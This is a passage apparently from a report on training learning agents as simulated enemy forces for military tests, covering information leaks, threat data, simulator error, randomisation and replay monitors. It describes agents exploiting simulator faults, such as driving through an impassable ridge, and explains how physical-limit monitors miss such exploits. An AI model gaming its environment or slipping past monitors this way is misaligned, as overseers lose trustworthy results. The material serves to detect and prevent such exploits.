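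The convoy is 5 km from the invented radar in the table and drives towards the bridge at 10 m/s, on a road that runs across the radar's line of sight. The radar's bearing error of 0.5° is about 0.0087 radians, which shifts the convoy's apparent position along the road by 5,000 × 0.0087, or about 44 m. The 20 m range error points across the road, so red can largely remove it by assuming that the convoy is on the road.

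After several scans, the tracking program also has an estimate of the convoy's speed, with an error of 2 m/s. If the errors in position and speed are independent, the uncertainty along the road t seconds after a measurement is

σ(t) = √(44² + (2t)²) metres.

Here σ is a standard deviation, so for normally distributed errors the convoy is within σ of the estimate about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose the radar places the convoy 960 m from the bridge when it is really 1,000 m away, and the program estimates the convoy's speed as 11 m/s. The last column of the next table shows what happens if the convoy instead brakes to a stop at 2 m/s² right after the measurement.

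| Time since measurement | True distance to bridge | Red's estimate | Uncertainty (σ) | True distance if the convoy brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s (report arrives) | 980 m | 938 m | 44 m | 984 m |
| 7 s | 930 m | 883 m | 46 m | 975 m |
| 12 s (just before the next report) | 880 m | 828 m | 50 m | 975 m |

At each moment, red would observe four numbers: the estimated distance, the estimated speed, the age of the measurement and the uncertainty. If the radar misses a scan, the age grows to 22 s and the uncertainty to 62 m. If the convoy brakes, red's estimate is 147 m wrong after 12 s, almost three times the stated uncertainty, because the formula assumes steady motion. Real tracking programs usually widen the uncertainty to allow for manoeuvres. Blue can gain a real advantage by braking unpredictably, but not against an opponent that receives the true state.

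A common shortcut is to add fresh random noise to the true position at every simulation step, which gives red far too much information. With one step per second, red receives ten independent measurements in the time the real radar takes to make one. A policy with memory can average them, allowing for the convoy's movement, and cut a 44 m error to about 44/√10, or 14 m. The simulator should instead draw the error once per scan. Some errors, such as those from a misaligned antenna, should stay the same for the whole battle, because averaging real measurements does not remove them.

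Exact speeds are another advantage that a real opponent may lack, since many sensors measure only position and have to derive speed from it. An experiment in the Brazilian thesis on air combat suggests how much such derived quantities can matter. Neural networks learned to imitate a pilot's commands from 30 recorded flights in a simulator. When Dantas and colleagues removed the aircraft's own velocities and accelerations from the input, the share of variation in the commands that a simple network could explain fell from 73% to 32%. For a network with memory, it fell from 97% to 67%, so memory recovered some of the missing information but not all of it. The experiment concerned the aircraft's own motion, so the loss for an agent tracking an enemy could be larger or smaller.

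### Where a leak can enter

The layout of red's observation can reveal facts that the radar model is meant to hide. *BVR Sim* presents the scene as a table, with a row of 40 numbers for each aircraft on either side and for a limited number of missiles. Rows for absent objects contain zeros. If a tester adapts such a table for red and gives each undetected aircraft a row of zeros except for a flag that marks it as alive, red can count the undetected aircraft and notice when one of them dies. To prevent this, the row for an undetected aircraft must look exactly like the row for one that doesn't exist. A field for "the nearest enemy" also leaks information if the software picks that enemy from the true state instead of from red's tracks.

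Object numbers can leak information too. If the simulator always gives the driverless vehicle number 1 and the trucks numbers 2 to 4, and the tracks keep those numbers, red can tell which blip is which at any distance. It can also recognise a truck that goes behind a hill and comes out again. Tracks should get new numbers in the order red detects them.

Red units can realistically share information only as far as their radios allow. In one of the Brazilian experiments, two aircraft used the same policy and received a shared observation of the whole scene. The simulated aircraft had a datalink, but a specification would have to state what data the link carries and how late the data arrives. If two red vehicles read from the same block of memory, they share information without delay or loss, even through the ridge, and blue can't jam it.

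The simulator's signals can also reveal facts about blue. If a battle ends as soon as the last truck is destroyed, a red force that has hit three trucks can infer from the battle continuing that a target remains, whereas a real crew would have to look through the smoke. If a fire command works only when a target is in range, red can search for targets by trying to shoot. *BVR Sim* limits this risk by choosing only among targets that the aircraft is already tracking.

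Programmers can check for many of these leaks before training. They run the same moment of a battle twice with the same random numbers, but move an undetected truck by 500 m in the second run. Red's observation should be identical in both runs. This check takes minutes, whereas a leak found after a win is found only once the training budget has been spent.

### Using the true state in the reward

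Computing red's reward from the true state is often right. In *BVR Gym*, the evading agent never sees the missile's position, but its reward at the end is the true miss distance, the smallest gap between aircraft and missile during the flight. This doesn't leak hidden information to the agent, because the reward is used only during training. If s is the true state, o the observation and a the action, the reward R(s, a) can depend on the true state, while the policy π(a | o) chooses actions from the observation alone.

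If two missiles produce the same observations, the agent has to respond to both in the same way, wherever they are. It can learn from the reward which turn works best on average against a missile launched from a given place. A pilot learns much the same thing in a debriefing that shows where the missile went. An agent that received the missile's true position during play could fit each turn to that particular missile, which no pilot in that situation can do.

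Some training methods also use a critic, a second neural network that estimates how well a battle is going. *BVR Sim* can supply a critic with the combined observations of several agents. This is harmless as long as the critic does not help choose actions after training.

Information used in training can still reach red during play. Some agents receive their latest reward as an input, so if the reward is based on distance to the convoy, red could infer how far away the convoy is. An agent that continues to learn during the test has the same problem. Red can also learn facts that are the same in every training battle. If the convoy always starts from the same point, red will memorise that point without ever observing it. Starting positions and times should vary at least as much as they would for an enemy with the prior knowledge listed in the specification.

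### Where threat data come from

For a major US programme, the main source on the opponent is the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report, which the Department of Defense (DoD) defines as the authoritative threat assessment for that programme. Intelligence centres write these reports, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) validates the ones for certain major programmes. Under DoD's 2024 instruction on simulation, DIA also makes the final decision on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately.

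The best evidence about an opponent's equipment comes from the equipment itself. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes a joint office of DOT&E and DIA that helps to obtain foreign weapons for testing. When the office can't get a weapon, it supplies intelligence for building a stand-in and oversees checks of how far the stand-in may differ from the original. The office's database holds information on about 3,380 threats. DOT&E says the office has also produced a baseline assessment, for use in models, of an adversary's surveillance capabilities in a potentially contested region.

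This material suits the entries for sensors, movement and weapons. Acceptable losses and decision time are harder to fill in because nobody can measure them on a captured vehicle, though doctrine gives some evidence of intent.

Researchers outside government often have to work from public sources. Scukins and colleagues modelled their missile on open estimates because the real performance figures are classified, and they cite Wikipedia's article on the AIM-120. This is reasonable for research, but in a specification for a real test these estimates would get a low confidence level. According to DoD's guidebook, threat reports without formal validation are often better than none. The specification still has to state the confidence level alongside each figure, and the department's instruction on simulation requires validation records to list the source and date of the data.

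### Using several plausible opponents

Suppose instead that nobody has captured the radar, and analysts put its range at anywhere from 6 to 11 km. In this invented example, one opponent is trained with a range of 8 km, near the middle, and wins 12% of its battles. The standard error is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 test runs and about 0.1 with 100,000, but it measures only chance variation. If the real radar reaches 11 km, every run contains the same mistake. The Department of Defense notes in its manual that more samples reduce statistical uncertainty but not an unknown, constant error.

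It is better to train separate opponents for radar detection ranges of 6, 8 and 11 km, because a red force that can see further may find different tactics. If they win 5%, 12% and 40% of their battles, the tester has learned that the result depends mostly on the radar's detection range, which nobody knows.

The number of opponents grows quickly, since three possible values for each of three uncertain entries already make 27. Testers can choose among them by looking for thresholds. US programmes identify *critical intelligence parameters*, levels of foreign capability at which a US system's mission may fail. If the convoy's plan stops working once red's radar reaches 9 km, testers need opponents with ranges above and below 9 km more than they need a third at 7 km. They should also choose values that could plausibly occur together, because an opponent with the best plausible radar, the most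 missiles and the fastest crews may be more than any country could afford.

Some opponents should represent the threats expected at later dates. The Department of the Air Force wants the threats behind a requirement assessed both at the date when a system is due to enter service and through its expected life. DoD (2024) also requires operational tests to cover the relevant threats expected during a programme's life, including AI-based ones. The specification will need revision as new intelligence arrives. This is consistent with the Defense Science Board (2024), a Pentagon advisory panel, which calls for continuous testing and threat assessment.

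### Physical limits and habits

A tight specification can exclude the surprises that testers wanted a learned opponent to find. If red's vehicles must stay on the road because the enemy's usually do, red will never discover the ambush behind the farm buildings. An incomplete list of actions has the same effect. The red vehicles in the valley can only drive, look and fire missiles. But DOT&E reports that, for upcoming tests of the Army's Autonomous Transport System-Vehicle, testers have found a way to imitate an enemy who uses lasers to degrade the vehicle's lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. If red can't do that, testers can't learn from it what happens to a convoy when the lead vehicle's lidar is degraded. A loose specification, by contrast, may let red win with instant reactions or unlimited missiles that the real enemy doesn't have.

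A reasonable compromise is to be strict about information and generous about tactics. Red gets data only if the specification names a sensor or source for it. It may try any action its equipment allows, even if nobody has seen the enemy do it.

The last column of the specification separates physical limits from habits. A vehicle's top speed or a missile's range won't change without new equipment, so the simulator should always enforce it. In the valley, crews must identify a target by camera before firing, which cuts the useful range of a 4 km missile to 2 km, but a commander could cancel that rule with one order. Testers can train one opponent that follows the enemy's present habits and another that obeys only the physical limits. If the first wins 4% of its battles and the second 15% (both figures are invented), blue has a weakness that the enemy could exploit by changing its orders.

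The crew's 15 s decision time might fall to 10 s with practice, and to almost nothing if software made the decision. But the radar would still scan only every 10 s and its reports would still arrive 2 s late, so even an instant decision would use a position between 2 and 12 s old.

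## Training an opponent that depends less on simulator errors

Even a red agent that fully follows its specification trains in a simulator with some errors. Several training methods can make red's tactics depend less on those errors. All of them have drawbacks, and any of them can stop red from finding a tactic that a real enemy would use.

### Why optimisation seeks out errors

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered people who estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to come top if its error is favourable. In their simplest example, three options are all truly worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected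 disappointment is 0.85.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. With a gap of one standard deviation between them, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which originally gave 0.22. With a gap of three standard deviations, it is only 0.07. A red tactic that is far better than all the others in reality will therefore usually win on merit, but when many tactics are about equally good, the simulator's errors largely decide which one comes top.

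In a hypothetical example, red can choose among 1,000 strategies whose true win rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The simulator adds an error to each win rate, and these errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the true win rates and errors are independent and normally distributed, the apparent win rates have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²), or 11.2 points. The highest of 1,000 normal values lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking strategy appears to win 40 + 3.24 × 11.2, or about 76%, of its games. But true differences between strategies account for only 5²/(5² + 10²), or a fifth, of the variance in apparent win rates. On average, therefore, only a fifth of that strategy's 36-point lead over the mean is real, and its true win rate is about 47%.

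| Strategies compared | Best in one simulator: apparent win rate | True win rate | Best in the average of four simulators: apparent win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57% | 43% | 51% | 45% |
| 100 | 68% | 46% | 58% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 47% | 63% | 51% |

Searching more strategies makes red slightly better but makes its score much more misleading. With one simulator, the score overstates red's performance by 14 points when the search covers 10 strategies and by 29 points when it covers 1,000.

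Averaging four simulators with independent errors halves the standard deviation of the error. Red's win rate in simulation then falls from 76% to 63%, while its true win rate rises from 47% to 51%. This gain disappears if the simulators all share the same errors, for example because they use the same missile model. If half of the error variance is shared, the win rates are about 70% in simulation and 49% in reality.

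Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same effect in robots that learn in simulation. Let θ be a policy's weights and ξ a simulator's settings, such as masses, friction and delays. J(θ, ξ) is the policy's expected total reward under those settings, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over n simulators with randomly drawn settings. The *simulation optimisation bias* is

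E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)],

where each maximum is over all policies θ. The left-hand term is the score of the best policy on the sampled simulators, averaged over many such samples. The right-hand term is the best that any one policy can achieve over the whole range of settings. The difference is never negative, even if the errors in the settings average zero, because each sample of simulators has its own lucky winner. It shrinks as n grows.

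In the invented case, the best of the 1,000 strategies truly wins about 56% of the time, so the bias is 76 − 56, or 20 points. The other 9 points of the overstatement arise because red chose a strategy that wins 47% of the time instead of the best one. Muratore and colleagues call this shortfall the optimality gap. For a tester, it means that red missed a weakness in blue.

Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards the average, and pulling harder when the estimates are noisier. Here the tester would keep a fifth of the 36-point lead and report 47%. But the tester sees only the total spread of 11.2 points and has to guess how much of it is error. A tester who guessed 5 points of error instead of 10 would keep four-fifths of the lead and report 69%.

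*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that its version of this correction, evaluated at Meta, reduces bias more than existing methods do, even when its assumptions are substantially wrong. But few testers have real battles from which to estimate a simulator's error. Shrinking every estimate by the same proportion also doesn't change which strategy ranks first, so the tester gets a better forecast but red keeps the same tactic.

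### How small errors accumulate

Errors also build up within a single battle. Suppose that at every step, the simulator's probabilities for what happens next differ from the real ones by at most ε in *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, follow the overlap between the simulated and the real distribution of states. At each step, at least a share 1 − ε of the existing overlap survives. After T steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, so the chance that a given policy wins can differ between the simulator and reality by at most

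1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ.

For ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the bound is about 39 percentage points. At one step every 0.4 s, 500 steps last 200 s, a short battle. Older versions of the bound added up the errors, which gives 50 points after 500 steps and an impossible 200 after 2,000.

Lobel and Parr show with a two-state example that an error of this size can occur. A military equivalent would be a red vehicle that stays hidden forever in the simulator, while in reality blue has a 0.1% chance of spotting it at each step. Nobody comparing single steps would notice the difference, but after 500 steps blue would have found the real vehicle in 39% of battles.

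In most battles the errors will partly cancel, and a policy that keeps adjusting its actions can recover from many of them. But training favours policies for which the errors add up to red's advantage. Lobel and Parr also note that a policy trained in a flawed simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound for a single policy. With ε = 0.0001 and 500 steps, that bound is about 5 percentage points, so red might miss a tactic with a win rate 10 percentage points higher.

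The bound holds only if ε covers every state that red can reach, but validation reports often give an average error instead. Suppose a simulator is exactly right about 995 of the 1,000 strategies but overstates the win rates of the other five, which drive through the ridge, by 50 percentage points. Its average error is a quarter of a point. Yet the strategy that looks best in this simulator appears to win 96% of the time and truly wins about 46%. Even if this simulator were averaged with three faultless ones, the best ridge strategy would look slightly better than the best of the other 995, at 58% against 56%.

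Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make this argument about learned simulators, which are neural networks trained to predict what happens next. A model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one transition that an adversary learns to visit repeatedly. In one of their experiments, with a simulated pendulum, a new training method raised the model's average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut its error from 0.178 to 0.081 in the regions where the pendulum's motion changes most sharply. Choosing a simulator by average error would have meant rejecting the one that was harder to exploit.

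### Noise over unreliable features

Robotics researchers met this problem in the 1990s, when they used evolutionary algorithms to design robot controllers in simulation. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, divides a simulation into two parts. The *base set* contains the interactions that the modeller deliberately represented and that a controller may rely on. The rest fills gaps in the program and has no counterpart in reality. Jakobi's method varies this filler randomly between trials, so a controller can score well consistently only by ignoring it. The method also varies the base set slightly, because no model of it is exact.

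Jakobi tested this on a robot 5.8 cm wide that had to drive down a corridor, notice on which side a lamp was shining, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and had no T-junction. When the simulated robot reached the end of one corridor, the software turned it by 90° and moved it to the middle of another. This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the infrared readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. Jakobi also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 cm. Jakobi reports that controllers which scored reliably in this crude simulation were extremely robust on the real robot.

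The noise has to vary between trials as well as within them. *Noise and The Reality Gap* (Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, 1995) describes experiments in which some simulations were noisier than the real robot, by the same amount in every trial. Controllers evolved that used the extra noise, and they failed badly on the real robot.

Testers could apply the method to the valley by making the ridge solid in some training battles and passable in others. Whether this works depends on how often the ridge is passable. Suppose that red wins 30% of battles by taking the road, and that by taking the shortcut it wins 90% when the ridge is passable and none when it is solid. If the ridge is passable half the time, red still wins 45% on average with the shortcut and keeps using it. The road becomes the better choice only if the ridge is passable in fewer than a third of the battles. Even then, if red can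 turn back from a solid ridge in time to use the road, it will learn to try the ridge first. When testers know about a fault like this one, they should repair it. Noise is more useful for features that they know are simulated poorly but can't model well, such as radar reflections from a village.

Jakobi warns that no successful controller evolves if there is too much variation, and that treating too many real features as filler may leave too little for the behaviour to develop. In the valley, testers who distrust the simulator's model of walls and hedges might randomise what blue's sensors detect around the farm. Red's ambush there would then fail at random, and red would learn to avoid the farm even if blue's real sensors have a blind spot there.

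### Randomised simulator parameters

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to the simulator's parameters. At the start of each training battle, the software picks random values for parameters such as friction, mass, sensor error and delay, so red has to find a policy that does well over the whole range.

Muratore and colleagues compared policies trained this way with policies trained on a single model that used the manufacturer's values. They tested both on two real machines, one that balances a ball on a tilting plate and one that balances a pole on a cart. The randomised policies worked in most trials without further training. The single-model policies had solved both tasks in simulation but succeeded in only two real trials with the ball and none with the pole. This is strong evidence for randomisation on small machines with a handful of uncertain physical values. A battle has many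 more, and some of its uncertainties, such as how blue's operators react, are not numbers in the simulator.

The method also estimates when training can stop. It trains a candidate policy on one set of random simulators, then trains several reference policies on other sets, starting each from the candidate. It compares each reference with the candidate on the simulators where the reference trained. If the references do much better there, the candidate has overfitted to its own set, and the process repeats with more simulators. Training ends when an upper confidence limit on the performance gap between the references and the candidate falls below a chosen threshold.

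This estimate takes a lot of computation. With ten reference policies, each using as many simulators as the candidate, only one-eleventh of the simulated experience trains the policy that the tester will use. If one training run took 44 hours, as the OpSim data collection by Goecks and colleagues did, a round of eleven runs would take about 20 days on the same computers. The confidence limit also covers only simulators drawn from the chosen range. If every simulator in the range has a passable ridge, the reference policies will drive through it too, and the gap will look small.

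*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that if the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the loss from training on randomised simulators grows more slowly than the length of the task. The average loss per step therefore becomes small in a long task. But here too, the result helps only if the set includes something close to the real world, and a short battle leaves red little time to work out which conditions it faces.

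The choice of randomization range therefore matters a great deal, but *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, notes that researchers rarely discuss it. Military sensors give a practical reason to use wide ranges. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, Search (2025) notes that a sensor's range, power and field of view can change with its software or hardware, and that fighters of the same model often carry different sensors. Search, a test pilot, calls rigidly trying to replicate exact detection performance a losing strategy, and instead proposes a simple F-16 training environment in which users can change sensors, tasks and threats within days.

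Randomisation can prevent an opponent from learning a real tactic that works in only part of the randomised range. In an invented example, red attacks from inside the dust cloud behind the trucks. The attack wins 80% of battles if the dust hides red for at least 3 s, and 10% otherwise. The real figure is 3.5 s, but the testers don't know this and draw values uniformly between 1 and 4 s. The dust lasts long enough in only a third of the training battles, so the tactic wins 33% on average. Red learns a routine attack that wins 40% in all conditions instead, although the dust attack would win 80% in the real valley.

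Part of the solution is to tell red what a real enemy would know. A real crew knows the range of its own missiles, even if analysts do not. If the training software varies that range and hides the value from red, red becomes more cautious than the crew would be. Red's observation should therefore include the values drawn for its own equipment, but not values the enemy couldn't measure. It could also include information about the dust, which a local enemy might well have.

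### The transferability approach

Randomisation treats all tactics alike, although a simulator may be reliable for some and useless for others. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, instead give the optimiser an estimate of where the simulation fails. Their *transferability function* takes a short description of a behaviour and predicts how closely the simulated result will match the real one. They fit it to a few tests on the real robot. The optimiser then searches for behaviours that score well on both the task and predicted transferability.

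In an invented example, one red tactic wins 76% of the time in the simulator and has a predicted transferability of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while another wins 55% of the time and has a predicted transferability of 0.9. A search that treats win rate and transferability as separate goals keeps both tactics, because it drops a tactic only when another beats it on both measures. This makes it less likely to discard unusual tactics than a search that uses a single combined score. Testers can still look at the 76% tactic and decide whether to try it in a live test.

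The main drawback is the need for live tests. A robotics laboratory can put a new controller on its robot in minutes, but testers of military systems seldom have the enemy's vehicle. They might use a stand-in vehicle, or treat a slower and more detailed simulator as the reality to match. With a simulator, the function predicts only whether a tactic will carry over to the more detailed simulator, and any faults the two simulators share remain. Tests used to train the function also can't serve later as independent evidence that red's tactic works.

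An unusual tactic is at a disadvantage here because nobody has tested anything like it. A function fitted to a dozen ordinary attacks along the road cannot reliably score an ambush at the farm. If it gives low scores to everything unfamiliar, the search will gradually return to attacks along the road. Testers can counter this by using some of their live tests on the behaviours whose predictions are most uncertain.

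### Penalties for improbable behaviour

*Adaptive stress testing* is a method of searching for the most probable ways in which a system can fail. A learning agent controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind or the mistakes of other drivers. It receives a bonus when the system fails, and at each step it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. Because probabilities are at most 1, their logarithms are zero or negative, so improbable disturbances cost more. The total is

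failure bonus + log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T),

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. A failure that needs a single 1-in-1,000 event costs 6.9 in natural logarithms. One that needs ten independent 1-in-10 events costs 23, because all ten together happen once in 10 billion times. The agent therefore prefers the first failure, which is also the one that engineers should worry about more.

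The method needs a believable probability for every disturbance. Engineers can measure sensor noise and gusts, but an enemy chooses its actions deliberately. If it discovers that blue copes badly with ambushes at bends, it will make them common. A penalty based on how rare such ambushes are today would therefore hide the weakness that the enemy will look for. Testers can more safely penalise behaviour that is improbable for physical reasons, such as a driver reversing the steering ten times a second, because vehicle trials can supply the probabilities and a commander's orders will not change them much.

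Some search methods restrict the size of a change instead of calculating its probability. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2025) presents Foresee, a tool that starts from simulated drives in which a self-driving car narrowly avoided a crash. Foresee replays the seconds around each near miss, either swapping the nearest other vehicle for a different model or giving it a random steering angle. In a study of 34,416 simulations, it found 38% more failures than an established failure predictor and 129% more than replaying randomly chosen moments.

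Foresee also shows a weakness of realism checks. Its developers regard the altered drives as realistic because they stay within the limits of the driving simulator, CARLA. That check can't catch a fault in CARLA itself, since the fault is within those limits too. The developers had to deal with one such fault, in which CARLA could place sensors on the road as invisible objects that vehicles then hit. Because the tool searches only near existing drives, it is also unlikely to find a failure that requires several road users to act quite differently from the start, as an enemy's plan might.

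### Staying close to recorded human behaviour

Another option is to keep red's behavior close to that of real crews. Pilot instructors already want simulated enemies that behave like human pilots. One method is *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns from recordings of people, but Gorton and colleagues report that such data are often scarce, noisy or incomplete. They also see value in the opposite approach, letting agents explore with few restrictions, for developing new tactics.

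A compromise is to train red on its usual reward minus a penalty for departing from a model of human behaviour. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, the best policy for a single decision has a simple form. It chooses each action with probability proportional to

h(a) × exp(Q(a)/β),

where h(a) is the probability that a human crew would choose action a, and Q(a) is the reward that red can expect from it. A large β keeps red close to the recordings, while a small β lets it pursue reward.

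The next table applies this formula to the valley, using invented values. Red's reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The model of human crews assigns the ridge a probability of one in a million, because such models rarely assign exactly zero.

| Red's choice | Human crews choose it | Win rate in the simulator | Red chooses it, β = 0.1 | Red chooses it, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack along the road | 99.9% | 10% | 97.7% | 9.7% |
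| Ambush at the farm | 0.1% | 40% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Drive through the ridge | 0.0001% | 90% | 0.3% | 86.4% |

With the larger β, red rarely uses either the ridge or the ambush. Halving β makes the ridge red's main tactic. With these numbers, no value of β makes the ambush the main tactic, because the exploit's reward is so much higher. The penalty would work better if the model gave the ridge a probability of exactly zero, which would rule it out at any β. But giving unrecorded tactics zero probability would rule out all of them, including good ones.

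Testers can still learn from training several red agents with different values of β and noting the values at which each tactic appears. A tactic that is common even at a large β is either close to present practice or very rewarding, and it deserves early attention. Each extra value requires another training run.

Records of where the simulator is accurate may be more useful for this purpose than records of human habits. Dann and colleagues describe two established approaches of this kind for learned models. One penalises an agent for actions outside the recorded data. The other trains several models on the data and treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. In the valley, red could be penalised for entering terrain where nobody has compared the simulated vehicle with a real one. The farm ambush would then carry no penalty if someone had driven a real vehicle around the farm for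 comparison, even if enemy crews rarely go there. Otherwise, the penalty would suppress the ambush until someone did. Disagreement between models is a weaker guide, since models trained on the same poor data can all make the same mistake.

### Patching and retraining

The most direct remedy is to find the simulator fault behind red's win, repair it and train red again. Testers should expect to repeat this many times, because red may move on to another fault, as the agents did in hide-and-seek.

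The invented case of the 1,000 strategies suggests how many corrections may be needed. Suppose that each time red settles on a strategy, testers can find its true win rate and correct the simulator for that strategy alone. After ten corrections, the next strategy still appears to win about 66% of the time but truly wins about 45%. Red settles on a strategy that the testers have already checked only after roughly 90 corrections, and that strategy truly wins about 55%, close to the best available. In practice, one repair usually corrects many strategies together, since making a ridge solid stops every route across it. But a repair can also introduce a new fault, and retraining may take days.

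Dann and colleagues automate this cycle for learned simulators. They train an agent whose reward is the size of the simulator's prediction error, so it seeks out the states where the simulator is most wrong. The software then collects real data from those states, retrains the simulator and repeats the process. They prove that the cycle converges under certain assumptions.

In the first demonstration, a strong wind blows in front of and inside a narrow gap in a wall. A model trained on random movements missed the wind, and the error-seeking agent concentrated on the gap until the model had learned the wind there. On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced errors in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The comparison model trained only on the initial data, which contained few examples from those regions, so part of the gain may come from better data.

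A further experiment was fairer because both methods could collect a million steps of data. The team then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator and tested them in the original environment. Policies trained with the error-seeking method's simulator came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those trained with the simulator from the ordinary method, which collected data by pursuing reward, failed on three.

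The "real" environment in these experiments was also a physics simulator, so data were easy to collect. For a combat simulator, each request for data about the worst states could require a day on a test range, and for some states, such as a missile striking a crewed aircraft, nobody can collect the data. The method is more practical for making a fast simulator match a slow, detailed one.

A patch that is too broad can suppress real tactics. Banning all off-road movement would stop red from crossing the ridge, but it would also remove the ambush behind the farm buildings. A narrower patch would enforce the specification's 30° slope limit. Testers can check that this patch does not block legitimate movement by driving simulated vehicles over ground that the real ones are known to manage.

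Testers investigate red's wins, so they mostly find faults that help red. A fault that makes red's radar too weak or discards red's orders produces no suspicious win, so it stays in the simulator. After many rounds of repairs, the simulator may therefore favor blue. Dann and colleagues avoid this in principle by counting an error whether the simulator overstates or understates a policy's value. Testers who patch by hand can do something similar by examining a random sample of red's defeats as carefully as its wins.

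## Finding out why the opponent won

The procedure for investigating a surprising win has six steps: preserve the run and replay it, look for breaches of physical limits, find the decisive moment, reduce the scenario to the smallest one that still produces the win, change one factor at a time, and retrain red where needed. This is more reliable than watching the replay and settling on a plausible story. The early steps are quick and sometimes enough to explain the win, whereas retraining can take days.

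*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published model of this procedure, although it audits simulated tests of robot arms and involves no opponent. In one run, a robot placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can shot out at 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it. The benchmark counted this as the robot's failure. The team used its auditing tool, SimuGuard, to trace such failures to a fault in the physics software.

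### Preserve the run and replay it

Testers need more than a video to find out why red won. The can's speed jumped within a single 4 ms physics step, between two camera frames, so the video showed the can flying but not what launched it. Testers should save the exact versions of the simulator, the scenario and both policies, along with the random seeds. For every step, they need the true state, red's observation, the actions each side ordered and the actions the simulator carried out. They should also keep a sample of red's defeats, because the later analysis compares wins with defeats.

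The replay has to match the original exactly. Otherwise, when a tester changes something and red loses, the tester can't tell whether the change caused the loss. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. Restarting from a saved midpoint didn't work, because once objects had touched, the restored runs drifted from the originals by millimetres to centimetres. The team also checked whether recording disturbed the simulation, and all 59 object paths they compared were identical with the recorder on and off.

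After changing the simulator, testers can replay a battle in two ways. They can repeat both sides' recorded actions, so that any new outcome comes from the simulator. They can also let the policies choose their actions again, which shows how each side would respond to the change, but once the replay differs from the original, the rest is a new battle.

### Look for breaches of physical limits

Automatic monitors can search thousands of logs for impossible events. For example, a speed monitor divides the distance between two logged positions by the time between them and compares the result with the top speed in the specification. It should not rely on the speed that the simulator reports, which may contain the error the monitor is meant to catch.

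An energy monitor checks that a vehicle gains no more energy than its engine can supply:

Δ(½mv² + mgh) ≤ P × Δt,

where m is mass, v speed, h height, g the acceleration due to gravity, P the engine's maximum power and Δt the time between log entries. Take an invented vehicle of 20 tonnes with a 400 kW engine. In one second it can gain at most 400 kJ, enough to lift it by about 2 m. If it rises 10 m in that second without slowing down, the energy came from a fault.

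A terrain monitor checks the whole path between logged positions against a map of water, walls and slopes too steep to cross. It could have flagged the armour that crossed impassable terrain in the US Army experiments. A line-of-sight monitor draws a line from red's sensor to the target whenever red fires or turns towards blue, and flags any case where something blocks it.

Each monitor misses some exploits. A vehicle that drives through the ridge at constant height and legal speed passes the speed and energy checks. It also passes the terrain check if the monitor uses the same faulty map as the simulator. The line-of-sight monitor raises false alarms when red acts on another unit's radar report, and misses a leak whenever the target happens to be in view. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) shows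 that a simple distance check can wrongly flag a site that terrain shields from a threat, and that a sequence of individually permissible steps can still amount to a breach. No monitor of this kind will detect that the simulator fails to deduct fuel or that a scoring rule awards too many points.

SimuGuard's speed detector flags an object that touched something in the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and changed velocity sharply within one step. It then discards events that gravity explains, by comparing the object's speed with that of free fall from the same height, and events in which the robot pushed the object through another body. Engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips physically implausible on the can-and-basket task, but only 26% and 30% of the flags they checked on two other benchmarks were real. Such a monitor can select runs for a person to inspect, but its flags alone can't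 establish that a run is implausible.

Small errors are harder to detect because the simulator's numerical error hides them. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026) tested energy monitoring on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*. At the standard time step of 0.2 s, the pendulum's energy drifted by about 0.4% from numerical error alone, and the monitor missed even a 30% error in a mass or a length. At 0.05 s, the drift was about 850 times smaller, and the monitor detected errors of 0.1%.

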